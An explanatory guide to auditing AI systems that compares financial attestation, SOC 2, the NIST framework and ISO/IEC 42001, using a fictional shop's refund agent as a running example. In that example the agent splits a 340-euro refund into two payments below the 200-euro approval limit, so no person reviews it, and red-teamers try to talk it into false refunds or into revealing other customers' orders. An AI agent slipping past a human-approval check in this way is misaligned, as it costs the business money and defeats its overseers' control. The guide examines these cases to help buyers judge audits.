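# Third-party auditing of AI systems: what auditors certify, how it compares with financial auditing, and the role of ISO/IEC 42001

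## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that can be used by prospective customers, regulators, insurers, investors and sometimes the company's own board. Accounting firms, certification bodies, specialist testing firms and non-profit research groups all do these audits. They brought different vocabularies to the work, so a buyer who asks for "an AI audit" can receive anything from a table of test scores to a signed opinion.

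The purpose of an AI audit is assurance, the justified confidence that an independent examination gives people who rely on a claim but usually cannot check it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, argues that people would still need this assurance if companies were more open. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and outsiders would often need an expert to interpret the rest.

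### Criteria, evidence and conclusion

Tarnholt, a fictional online shop with 300 staff, illustrates the parts of an audit. Its customer-service agent is an AI system that chats with customers and can issue refunds. The agent issues 12,000 refunds a month, and company rules require a human to approve any refund above 200 euros. The agent runs on a language model that Tarnholt rents from a large developer. The bank that processes Tarnholt's payments wants to know whether the approval rule is being followed.

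An auditor needs something to examine, here the refund process over three months, and criteria, the rules or standard to judge it against. The auditor then gathers evidence, which consists of records and statements that bear on the criteria and that someone else could verify, such as the agent's logs, the payment records and interviews with the staff who approve refunds. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes findings from the conclusion. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with the criteria, for instance that eleven refunds above the limit carry no approver's name. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgment, based on all the findings and the purpose of the audit. Because time and money are limited, auditors generally work from samples, and the reliability of the conclusion depends partly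 on how they chose those samples.

Much of the difficulty in auditing an AI system is in defining the criteria. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for testing and certification, the requirements must be defined before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. Brown (2026) uses fairness as an example in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. An auditor cannot check the bare claim that a system is fair, but can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

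Even a rule with a number in it leaves some questions open. Tarnholt's rule does not specify whether two refunds on the same order count as one, or whether a clerk's click on "approve" counts as approval if the clerk never opened the case. An auditor who waits until the evidence is in to answer such questions can reach almost any conclusion that suits the client.

### The parties

Accountants have worked out the roles in the most detail. Their international standard for assurance on subjects other than a company's past financial results is ISAE 3000, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is a national edition of it. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISAE 3000 still applies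 to work that concerns neither past financial information nor sustainability, so it covers work on AI.

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here Tarnholt, answers for the subject being examined. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users, here the bank, make decisions based on the result. Whoever agrees the terms with the auditor, and normally pays, is called the engaging party. Someone must also measure the subject against the criteria. If Tarnholt's staff count the approvals and the auditor checks their count, accountants call this an attestation engagement, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor does the counting.

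The auditor cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. Tarnholt can answer for the refund process, do the measuring and hire the auditor, all at once. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants says this combination occurs in many engagements, so a company often chooses and pays its own examiner. However, Tarnholt cannot be the only intended user. ISO's plainer terms are "auditee" for the organisation being examined and "audit client" for whoever requests the audit.

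In AI audits, the roles tend to be spread over more organisations. Brown describes a case in which a developer is the responsible party, a technical firm does the measuring, and a regulator both commissions the audit and relies on it. Tarnholt rents its model, and the model's developer takes no part in the audit. Tarnholt can show an auditor what its agent did with refunds, but it cannot show how the developer trained the model, and the developer has no obligation to the auditor unless a contract creates one.

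### First, second and third party

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. ISO/IEC also counts an audit by an outside body, such as a consultant, as first-party if that body acts for the organisation and under its control. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a user's interest in the result, as when the bank sends its own people to Tarnholt or pays a firm to go on its behalf. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Certification audits are third-party audits, and ISO groups statutory and regulatory audits with them.

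In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, said that insiders had better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because people may be more lenient with their own organisation than an outsider would be. Requiring organisations to publish their findings would not clearly solve this, since two trade associations warned NTIA that staff will look less hard for problems if they expect outsiders to read the results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations conduct them so differently and rarely share the results. An internal audit may well be better for finding faults early, but it is a poor way to convince outsiders such as a bank.

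Outside auditors can also work without a client. One example Verma and colleagues include is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. The journalists reported racial bias. Such investigators choose their own criteria and decide what to publish, but they can use only the evidence they can get from outside.

### Evaluations, certificates and attestation reports

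Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general word for any effort to establish the properties of an AI system or company. An audit can draw on two kinds of assessment: evaluation, which measures or describes those properties, and verification, which checks whether a particular statement is true.

A model evaluation typically gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. If a system that pays out money scores 94 per cent on following instructions, somebody still has to supply a criterion for whether that is good enough and take responsibility for the judgement. In a red-team exercise, people attack the system on purpose, for example by trying to talk Tarnholt's agent into refunding an order that nobody placed. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much harder to interpret, because the attackers may have lacked skill or time. Auditors can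 use either kind of work as evidence. Brown places assurance one layer above it, where an independent person weighs the test results and issues an opinion.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or system meets a standard. For example, a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The audit is the examination that precedes the decision to grant or refuse the certificate. ISO/IEC cautions that certification is not in itself a legal guarantee.

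Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, examine certification bodies and formally recognise them as competent, impartial and consistent in certifying against a given standard. Tarnholt can therefore earn a certificate, but the body that issues it holds the accreditation. A supplier that advertises its AI as "accredited" is either confusing the two terms or trying to mislead readers.

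"Attestation" is more confusing because it has two meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for any formal statement, based on a decision, that something meets its requirements, including both certificates and companies' own declarations. Accountants use it for a type of engagement. An attestation report gives an accountant's signed conclusion on a claim or a set of controls. Controls are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct something unwanted. The SOC 2 reports that software companies show customers as evidence of their security are attestation reports.

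A document labelled "attestation" may not contain a conclusion. CAMICO, an insurer of American accounting firms, lists three types of attestation engagement under US standards: examination, review and agreed-upon procedures. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, which does not count as assurance under ISAE 3000, the accountant carries out checks the client has settled in advance and reports the facts, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

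### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor who works under ISAE 3000 gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives the opinion that Tarnholt did, in all material respects, obtain approval for refunds above 200 euros. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that Tarnholt had failed to obtain that approval.

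For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of customer service, compare quarterly refund totals with quarterly approvals, and ask about anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the same auditor would probably test the approval control, examine individual refunds, and ask the bank for its records.

The risk of a wrong conclusion has three components. The subject may be prone to error, as an agent that moves money based on free conversation surely is. The company's controls may fail to catch an error. The auditor's tests may then miss it too, and this is the only component the auditor directly influences. If Tarnholt's approval screen is weak, the auditor has to test more to reach the same level of assurance. No formula determines how much more. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants leaves the weighing to professional judgement and says that auditors cannot ordinarily express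 the level of assurance as a number.

Limited assurance therefore covers a wide range, from work that adds clearly more than a trivial amount to users' confidence to work that stops just short of reasonable assurance. Because of this range, a limited-assurance report normally has a longer summary of the auditor's work than a reasonable-assurance report, and that summary is the best place for readers to start. Even reasonable assurance leaves some uncertainty, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other, so extra work does not make up for bad criteria.

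An AI system can give different answers to the same request on different runs, and Brown points out that nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample for an audit. Certificates to management-system standards carry neither label. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for developers of the most capable models.

### Four things an auditor may examine

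An AI audit can examine any of four things, and its report is of little use to a reader who does not know which.

| Object | What an auditor might ask about Tarnholt |
|---|---|
| Management system: the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation pursues an aim | Does the company assess the risks of its AI, make someone responsible for them and act on what it learns? |
| One deployed system | Do the agent, the payment software and the human approvers together handle refunds as they should? |
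| A model | How reliably does the rented language model follow instructions, and how easily can a customer manipulate it? |
| A specific claim | Did a person approve every refund above 200 euros between January and March? |

Suppose a customer returns goods worth 340 euros and the agent pays the refund in two instalments of 170. Neither instalment exceeds the limit, so no approver sees the case. The specific claim is still true, because a person did approve every refund above 200 euros. The model may have excellent test results, since nobody told it not to split payments. The management system may also conform, because Tarnholt has a refund policy, a manager responsible for it and minutes of the meetings where staff reviewed it. Only an auditor who examined the deployed system and matched refunds to orders would be likely to notice that customers are receiving more than 200 euros for a return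 without anyone's approval.

Brown makes the same point with the example of a company that has excellent governance documents and a biased hiring model. He says a management-system audit will not catch the bias. Brown has a stake in the distinction because his firm, BABL AI, audits AI systems, and "will not" is slightly too strong. A management-system auditor who asks to see the bias tests may discover that nobody ran any, but would still not have measured the bias.

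A bad result for one part does not reliably carry over to the whole system either. The rented model might promise a persistent customer 500 euros, while the payment software releases nothing until a person approves. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a correct examination of one part. Even if the model stays the same, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model) or access to one more tool can change what the agent does, and an earlier test result then describes a configuration that Tarnholt no longer runs. The company may also own other AI systems that the auditor never saw.

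Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a company like Tarnholt would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. This seems excessive for the refund limit, because ordinary payment software can enforce a threshold whatever the model does. The argument is stronger where no simple rule can constrain the model, for example if the bank wanted to know whether the agent treats customers equally well whatever language they write in.

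## Choosing what to audit against

An auditor's conclusion covers only what the criteria cover. Tarnholt's 340-euro refund, paid in two instalments, met the rule that a person approves every refund above 200 euros. If the rule had required a person's approval whenever a customer receives more than 200 euros for one return, the auditor would have found a failure in the same records.

Some laws prescribe the audit criteria. Otherwise, the company paying for the audit usually picks a published standard or writes its own criteria, and there is no settled set for AI. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first works out which AI risks it faces and what it wants to prevent, and the criteria follow from that. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY adds that auditors start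 from published frameworks but have to supplement them, because an AI system that books holidays and one that helps with heart surgery need very different levels of precision.

The buyer who will rely on the report seldom takes part in this negotiation, while the company knows its own weak spots. ISAE 3000 partly protects the buyer by requiring criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are incomplete if they omit something that could reasonably affect the users' decisions. An accountant who knows that the bank worries about unapproved payments should therefore object to a criterion that ignores split refunds, but the accountant has to think of split refunds first. The bank is safer if it tells Tarnholt in writing, before the audit starts, which event it fears.

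### What accountants may conclude

American accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), their professional body. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes these standards as building blocks. Section AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The accountant adds a section from the 200 series for the type of engagement, and one from the 300 series if there is one for the subject. Financial forecasts and compliance with laws have their own sections, but AI has none, so an accountant who examines Tarnholt's refunds works from the general rules.

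An examination gives reasonable assurance and ends in an opinion. For Tarnholt, the opinion might read: "In our opinion, Tarnholt's statement that a person approved every refund above 200 euros between January and March is fairly stated, in all material respects." An error is material if it could change what the report's users decide. The accountant decides whether eleven refunds without an approver's name are material. If they are, the accountant must either qualify the opinion, usually with the words "except for", or conclude that the statement is wrong. A buyer who would not tolerate even one unapproved refund should have that written into the criteria.

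A review gives limited assurance. The accountant writes that, based on the review, they are "not aware of any material modifications that should be made" to Tarnholt's statement. Under ISAE 3000, the usual wording is that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. AT-C 210, the section of the American rules on reviews, bars accountants from reviewing internal control. An American firm could therefore review Tarnholt's count of approved refunds, but Tarnholt would have to pay for an examination to get a conclusion on whether the approval control works.

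A report on agreed-upon procedures, under AT-C 215, might read, "We compared 60 refunds above 200 euros with the approval log and found an approver's name for 58." The report then states that the accountant gives no opinion or conclusion. *AI Accuracy*, in which the accounting firm Sensiba describes its own service, lists tests that a client might order for an AI system. The accountant could recalculate a model's accuracy on a sample, inspect its training records, or examine how the company monitors for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change.

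Sensiba markets the service as a way to tell whether a customer can trust the AI, but a list of facts is not enough to establish that. These reports are most useful when the buyer has set the procedures. Buyers who have not set them should ask who chose the procedures.

### SOC 2

Software buyers most often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which concerns a service organisation, a company that runs a system on behalf of others. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 1 report examines controls that affect the customers' own financial reporting. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a report for general use. A SOC 2 report is an examination, so the attestation standards above govern the accountant's work. The company writes a description of its system, and the accountant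 gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

The AICPA's trust services criteria cover those five subjects. Nearly every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides which of the other four to add. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, which are examples of what a good control might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* states that a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have quite different controls.

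A report can be Type I or Type II. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, defines Type I as an evaluation of how the company designed and implemented its controls at a specified date. Type II adds operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked throughout a defined period. Suppose a Tarnholt engineer switched off the approval screen for nine days in February. A Type I report dated 31 March would not show this. In a Type II examination of January to June, the accountant would have a fair chance of finding it, because the work includes testing records from across the six months.

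A SOC 2 examination covers AI wherever it is part of the system the company describes. KPMG, in a notice for a course on the subject, mentions AI in the service itself, in the operation of controls, in software development, in monitoring and at suppliers. At Tarnholt, an accountant could test who may change the agent's system prompt, which customer records the agent can open and whether anyone reviews its logs. These tests would not establish whether the agent gives correct answers. Sensiba writes that traditional SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias. The firm sells the alternative, but its description of the usual report is accurate.

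Processing integrity comes closest to filling the gap. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and a large refund that nobody approved is plainly unauthorised. But many SOC 2 reports leave it out, and in those that include it, the accountant judges the controls against the company's commitments to its customers. If Tarnholt has promised only that a person approves single refunds above 200 euros, the audit will again miss large refunds split into smaller ones. The report may also use the carve-out method, in which Tarnholt's description mentions the role of the rented model's developer but excludes the developer's controls, and the accountant does not test them.

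### The revisions proposed in 2026

The AICPA is revising both the rules for carrying out examinations and the criteria for SOC 2, in separate projects on different timetables. Neither revision was final in early December 2026.

The Auditing Standards Board, which writes the attestation standards, published its main draft on 26 February and related amendments on 25 March. The AICPA (2026) gave sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as examples of areas where accountants face new demand when it announced the project, but did not mention AI. The changes could still affect AI audits. According to Bright Defense, accountants would have to follow more detailed rules on whether information is relevant and reliable enough to use as evidence, do more to assess risk, and consider fraud that affects the subject. Stricter rules on reliability would matter in an AI audit because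 much of the evidence is logs that the audited system produced.

The comment period closed on 30 June, and AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) counts 23 responses. Grant Thornton's *Comment* objects that parts of the draft make its structure needlessly complex. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had no significant problem with the proposed start date, as long as the board issues the final text by 30 June 2027. The board discussed the comments in August 2026, and the AICPA expects the board to adopt the standards in 2027. The standards would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

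In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new trust services criteria that deals with AI directly. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (tricking a model through its instructions), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), training data, the disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

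These additions may have less effect than they appear to. If points of focus remain optional, a company could earn a clean report under the new criteria without any control aimed at prompt manipulation, as long as its other controls met the criterion. Still, an accountant is more likely to ask about prompt manipulation if it is on the list. Until the new criteria take effect, most SOC 2 reports will use the 2017 criteria, whose points of focus the AICPA last revised in 2022.

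The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are preparing a joint certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch is expected in early 2027.

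### Why the NIST framework yields no certificate

Many companies start from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is free and voluntary. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Saxton (2026) counts 72 items in the framework, which he matches to his own set of controls in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*. One item, GOVERN 1.1, calls for an organisation to understand, manage and document the legal requirements for its AI.

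The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) gives sensible advice, but a certification body needs requirements that a company can fail. The framework does not specify how thorough a company's documents must be, who must review them or how often, because NIST meant organisations of every kind to adapt it. NIST also runs no certification scheme for it, so a supplier that calls itself "NIST AI RMF certified" has at most a certificate from a private firm. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets requirements that certification bodies can audit.

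An accountant can still use the framework as a starting point. Tarnholt might turn GOVERN 1.1 into the statement that its lawyer checked the refund agent against consumer law every quarter and recorded the result. The accountant could examine that statement, but the opinion would cover only the lawyer's checks, not Tarnholt's compliance with the framework as a whole.

### The main options compared

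The same firm may sell several of the options below. For example, CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) describes how Aprio, an accounting firm, can now also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a firm's name on a document what kind of examination took place.

| Option | Object examined | Period covered | Does the auditor test the AI system itself? | Form of result | Who may issue it |
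|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination (AT-C 205) or reasonable assurance (ISAE 3000) | A specific claim or set of controls | A date or period, as agreed | If the criteria call for it | Opinion | US standards: a licensed CPA firm. ISAE 3000: usually an accounting firm, or others bound by equally strict ethics and quality rules |
| Review (AT-C 210) or limited assurance (ISAE 3000) | A specific claim; under US rules, not internal control | A date or period, as agreed | Seldom in depth | Statement that the auditor found no sign of material error | As for an examination |
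| Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | Whatever the client specifies | Whatever the client specifies | If the client orders it | List of tests and facts, no opinion | A licensed CPA firm |
| SOC 2 Type I | System description and design of controls | One date | No | Opinion | A licensed CPA firm |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus operation of controls | A period, often 3 to 12 months | Tests the controls around it, seldom its answers | Opinion, with tests and results | A licensed CPA firm |
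| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | The time of the audit; the certificate runs for three years, with yearly checks | No, though the auditor may read the company's own tests | Certificate | A certification body, preferably an accredited one |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | A year, with tests at least quarterly | Yes | Certificate | AIUC, after an audit by a firm it has approved |
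| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | Any | If the organisation chooses | Self-assessment or adviser's report | Anyone; no official certificate exists |

Suppose Tarnholt starts running its customer-service agent for other shops, which makes it a service organisation. An online pharmacy is interested in the agent but fears that its customers' orders will leak. The pharmacy should ask for a SOC 2 Type II report that covers security, confidentiality and privacy, and check that the system description includes the agent and its chat logs. If the report carves out the model's developer, the pharmacy needs the developer's report too.

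The pharmacy might still worry that a stranger could talk the agent into revealing somebody else's order. If the software lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's records, that ordinary access control prevents the leak, and the SOC 2 report may be enough. If the agent can search every order, the pharmacy should also want someone to test the agent itself by attacking it, either in an AIUC-1 audit or under procedures the pharmacy specifies.

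A furniture shop considering the same service worries about wrong refunds. A SOC 2 report on security alone would hardly help, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that Tarnholt has a process for managing AI risk, but not what the agent paid out. The shop could ask for an examination against a criterion written for this purpose: no customer receives more than the price of the returned goods, and a person approves any refund total above 200 euros per return before it is paid.

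Agreed-upon procedures would probably be cheaper and nearly as good, if the furniture shop writes them. The accountant could use a computer to match all 36,000 refunds from one quarter to their orders and list every return that breaks either rule. The results would still cover only Tarnholt's own business, where most refunds are small. Almost every returned sofa costs more than 200 euros, so the approvers would face far more cases than they do now and might start approving them without checking. The furniture shop should have the accountant repeat the procedures on its own refunds after the first three months.

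## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

How much an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth to a buyer depends on what the standard makes a company do.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard, which their artificial intelligence subcommittee, SC 42, wrote. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) gives the publication date as 18 December 2023. IEC (2023) calls the standard the world's first for AI management systems. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), any organisation of any size that provides or uses products or services that include AI can apply it. This covers both Tarnholt, which rents its model, and the developer that trained the model.

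Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. An auditor works mainly from clauses 4 to 10, where the word "shall" marks each requirement, and from Annex A, a list of controls. The clause numbers and titles match those of ISO's other management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The certification body DQS notes that a company already following one of those standards can extend its internal audits and management reviews to cover AI.

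### Clauses 4 to 10

India adopted the full text without changes in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

Clause 4, on context, requires Tarnholt to determine which laws, contracts and other circumstances affect its AI, including whether climate change is relevant, and what role it plays for each AI system. It must also identify interested parties, such as the bank, and decide which of their requirements the management system will address. Tarnholt then sets the management system's scope, and the written scope is the main record. It doesn't have to document the analysis behind the scope, so an auditor may need interviews to find out whether anyone considered the bank.

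Under clause 5, on leadership, top management must issue a written AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. Top management must also provide the resources, assign someone to keep the system in line with the standard, and have someone report back on how it performs. The policy is the written record for this clause, and at a company of Tarnholt's size it might fill a page.

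Most of the difficult work is in clause 6, on planning, which covers the risk assessment, the choice of controls and the impact assessment, all described below. The company must record the results of each. It must also set written AI objectives, measurable "if practicable", and decide who will pursue each one, by when, and how to judge the outcome.

Clause 7, on support, requires people whose work affects the AI to be competent and the company to keep evidence of this, such as training records. These people must also know the AI policy and what happens if the company fails to follow the standard. If a refund approver has never heard of the policy, the company doesn't meet this requirement, even if she signed the training sheet. The clause also requires version control and protection for the relevant documents.

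Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out its plans by putting the controls in place, monitoring whether they work, and managing changes. It must also control relevant outside services, which at Tarnholt include the rented model. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when a significant change comes up. If Tarnholt wants to let the agent issue vouchers as well as refunds, new assessments are probably due. The company must keep the results of every assessment and treatment, and enough other records to give confidence that the processes ran as planned.

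Clause 9, on performance evaluation, has three parts. The company must decide what to measure and keep the results. It must run internal audits with objective, impartial auditors and keep records of the audit programme and findings. Top management must then review the whole system, including past failures and audit results, and record its decisions.

Clause 10, on improvement, applies when something has gone wrong. Suppose an internal audit finds eleven refunds above 200 euros with no approver's name. Tarnholt must correct them and deal with the consequences. It must also find out why the approval screen let them through and whether the same gap exists elsewhere, for example in exchanges. Later it must check whether the fix worked, and keep a record of the nonconformity, the action and the result.

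### The controls in Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns about an AI system |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that the system uses |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Assess and document possible effects on individuals and groups |
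| A.6 Life cycle of the AI system | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harm that the system causes |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Make sure people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among the company, its suppliers and its customers |

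A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A, and it can design its own. It uses the annex as a checklist to test its choices. Annex B adds guidance on each control. For reporting concerns, it recommends anonymity or confidentiality, qualified staff to handle reports, and protection from reprisals. A company must consider this guidance but does not have to explain why it departed from it.

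### From a risk to a control

The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies the risks that could affect its AI objectives. For each risk, it assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and determines the level of risk. It compares that level with the criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The method must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, so a score must not depend on which manager takes part.

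For the risks it decides to treat, the company chooses what to do and determines which controls are necessary. It compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and adds its own where the annex has nothing suitable. The company then writes a treatment plan, which describes how it will deal with the risks, and a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. The designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The statement is easier to finish once the company has settled the necessary controls in the plan, and the standard allows this order even though Clause 6.1.3 mentions the statement first.

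Suppose Tarnholt's finance staff compare 400 refunds with the orders and the returned goods, and find that six were too high, by 45 euros on average. At that rate of 1.5 per cent, about 180 of the 12,000 refunds made each month would be wrong, and Tarnholt would lose about 8,100 euros a month. Its risk criteria allow a monthly loss of 2,000 euros. The sample is small, but even if the true rate were half as high, the loss would be about twice the limit.

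| Document | What Tarnholt writes |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The agent pays customers more than Tarnholt owes them, sometimes in instalments that stay below the approval limit. Estimated loss: 8,100 euros a month. Limit: 2,000. Unacceptable. |
| Treatment plan | By 1 May, the head of payments changes the payment software. It will add up all refunds for one return, block any total above the price of the goods, and hold any total above 200 euros until a person approves it. Target: no more than 3 wrong refunds per 1,000. |
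| Statement of applicability | Included because of this risk: the new refund check (Tarnholt's own control), monitoring (A.6.2.6), event logs (A.6.2.8), and objectives for responsible use (A.9.3), under which Annex B suggests human reviewers who can override the AI. |
| Evidence | Tests of the new software before launch, the approval log, a monthly comparison of 1,000 refunds with orders and returned goods, and the operations director's signed acceptance of a remaining loss of about 1,600 euros a month. |

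An auditor can start from the risk and ask to see the software check working, or start from a refund in the log and ask which control should have stopped it. If the monthly comparison finds nine wrong refunds in 1,000, Tarnholt has missed its own target, and clause 8.1 requires it to consider corrective action. If nobody reacted, the auditor can report a clear failure.

### The impact assessment

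The refund example counts only the money that Tarnholt loses. If the agent misunderstands a customer's halting English and refuses her a 60-euro refund she is owed, Tarnholt keeps the money, so a risk assessment that covers only the company's losses won't include the harm to her.

Clause 6.1.4 therefore requires a separate AI system impact assessment. The company must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must consider the setting and country where the system operates, and record the result. Annex B suggests looking at areas such as fairness, financial consequences and accessibility, and at the needs of children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers. At Tarnholt, the workers include the staff who approve refunds. DQS recommends ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 guidance standard, for companies that need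 more help with the method.

The audit firm Schellman gives a useful first approximation of the difference: the impact assessment covers people outside the company, while the risk assessment covers the company and its objectives. But the risk assessment must also consider consequences for individuals and societies. In Schellman's own example, a company called StackAware, the risk assessment had already identified political bias and infringement of others' copyright.

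A clearer difference is that a risk assessment starts from the company's objectives and ranks which risks to treat, while an impact assessment starts from one AI system and the people it affects. The impact assessment has no pass mark, and although the company has to consider the results in its risk assessment, it again applies its own criteria there. Tarnholt could record that the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers with weak English, rate the risk as acceptable, and carry on, though it would at least have a written record of the problem and a manager responsible for accepting it.

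### What the company decides for itself

The standard sets no threshold for accuracy, fairness or safety. Annex B recommends that a company define acceptable error rates, but leaves the rates to the company. In its example, an organisation chooses the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, and then decides what score the system should reach. The standard lists fairness among the objectives a company might adopt. The company also decides how often to audit itself, how long to keep its logs, and which parts of the business the management system covers.

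If Tarnholt had set its limit at 10,000 euros a month, the loss of 8,100 euros would have been acceptable, and it could have met the requirements on risk treatment without changing the agent. Tarnholt can also exclude Annex A controls, for example because its risk assessment shows no need for them or because no law or contract requires them. It might exclude controls on data for developing AI, since it trains no models. If it excluded event logs for an agent that pays out money, an auditor should question the reason closely.

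There is a good argument for this freedom. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* recommends the standard to any business, because it covers AI management across an organisation rather than the details of particular applications. A general standard that set one error rate would be too lax for a hospital or too strict for a shop. The right rate may also depend on what the AI replaced. Annex B suggests comparing the system with existing practice, and if Tarnholt's clerks used to overpay 3 per cent of refunds, an agent that overpays 1.5 per cent is an improvement.

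The opposing argument is that such a certificate covers a process without examining the product. Modulos, which sells AI-governance software, compares it to certifying that a house is well managed, when the law covers the safety of each thing made inside. Modulos profits when companies need more than the certificate, but the wording of Annex A supports its argument. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. Control A.6.2.4, on testing, requires the organisation to define and document its tests and the criteria for using them. The recommendation to then evaluate the system against those criteria appears only in Annex B, as guidance.

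Control A.6.2.4 alone would let a company write a test plan and never run it. Other clauses close most of this gap. A company must implement the controls it has chosen and monitor whether they work (clause 8.1), and it must keep the results of its measurements (clause 9.1). The definition of "performance" includes the results that AI systems achieve, so an auditor has good grounds to ask how many refunds were wrong. But a high number counts as a failure only if it breaks a law, a contract or a limit that the company accepted.

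The objection matters more for a buyer. ISO and IEC did not set a number because no single one could suit everyone, but Tarnholt's number still determines how much its customers can lose. A bank or shop that relies on the certificate should ask Tarnholt for its risk criteria and its statement of applicability. Tarnholt must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it some room to refuse.

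### The EU AI Act and EN 18286

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, places many of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Article 17 requires these providers to have a quality management system. They can show that they comply by following a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers, once the Official Journal of the EU has cited the standard, the authorities must presume that whoever follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity.

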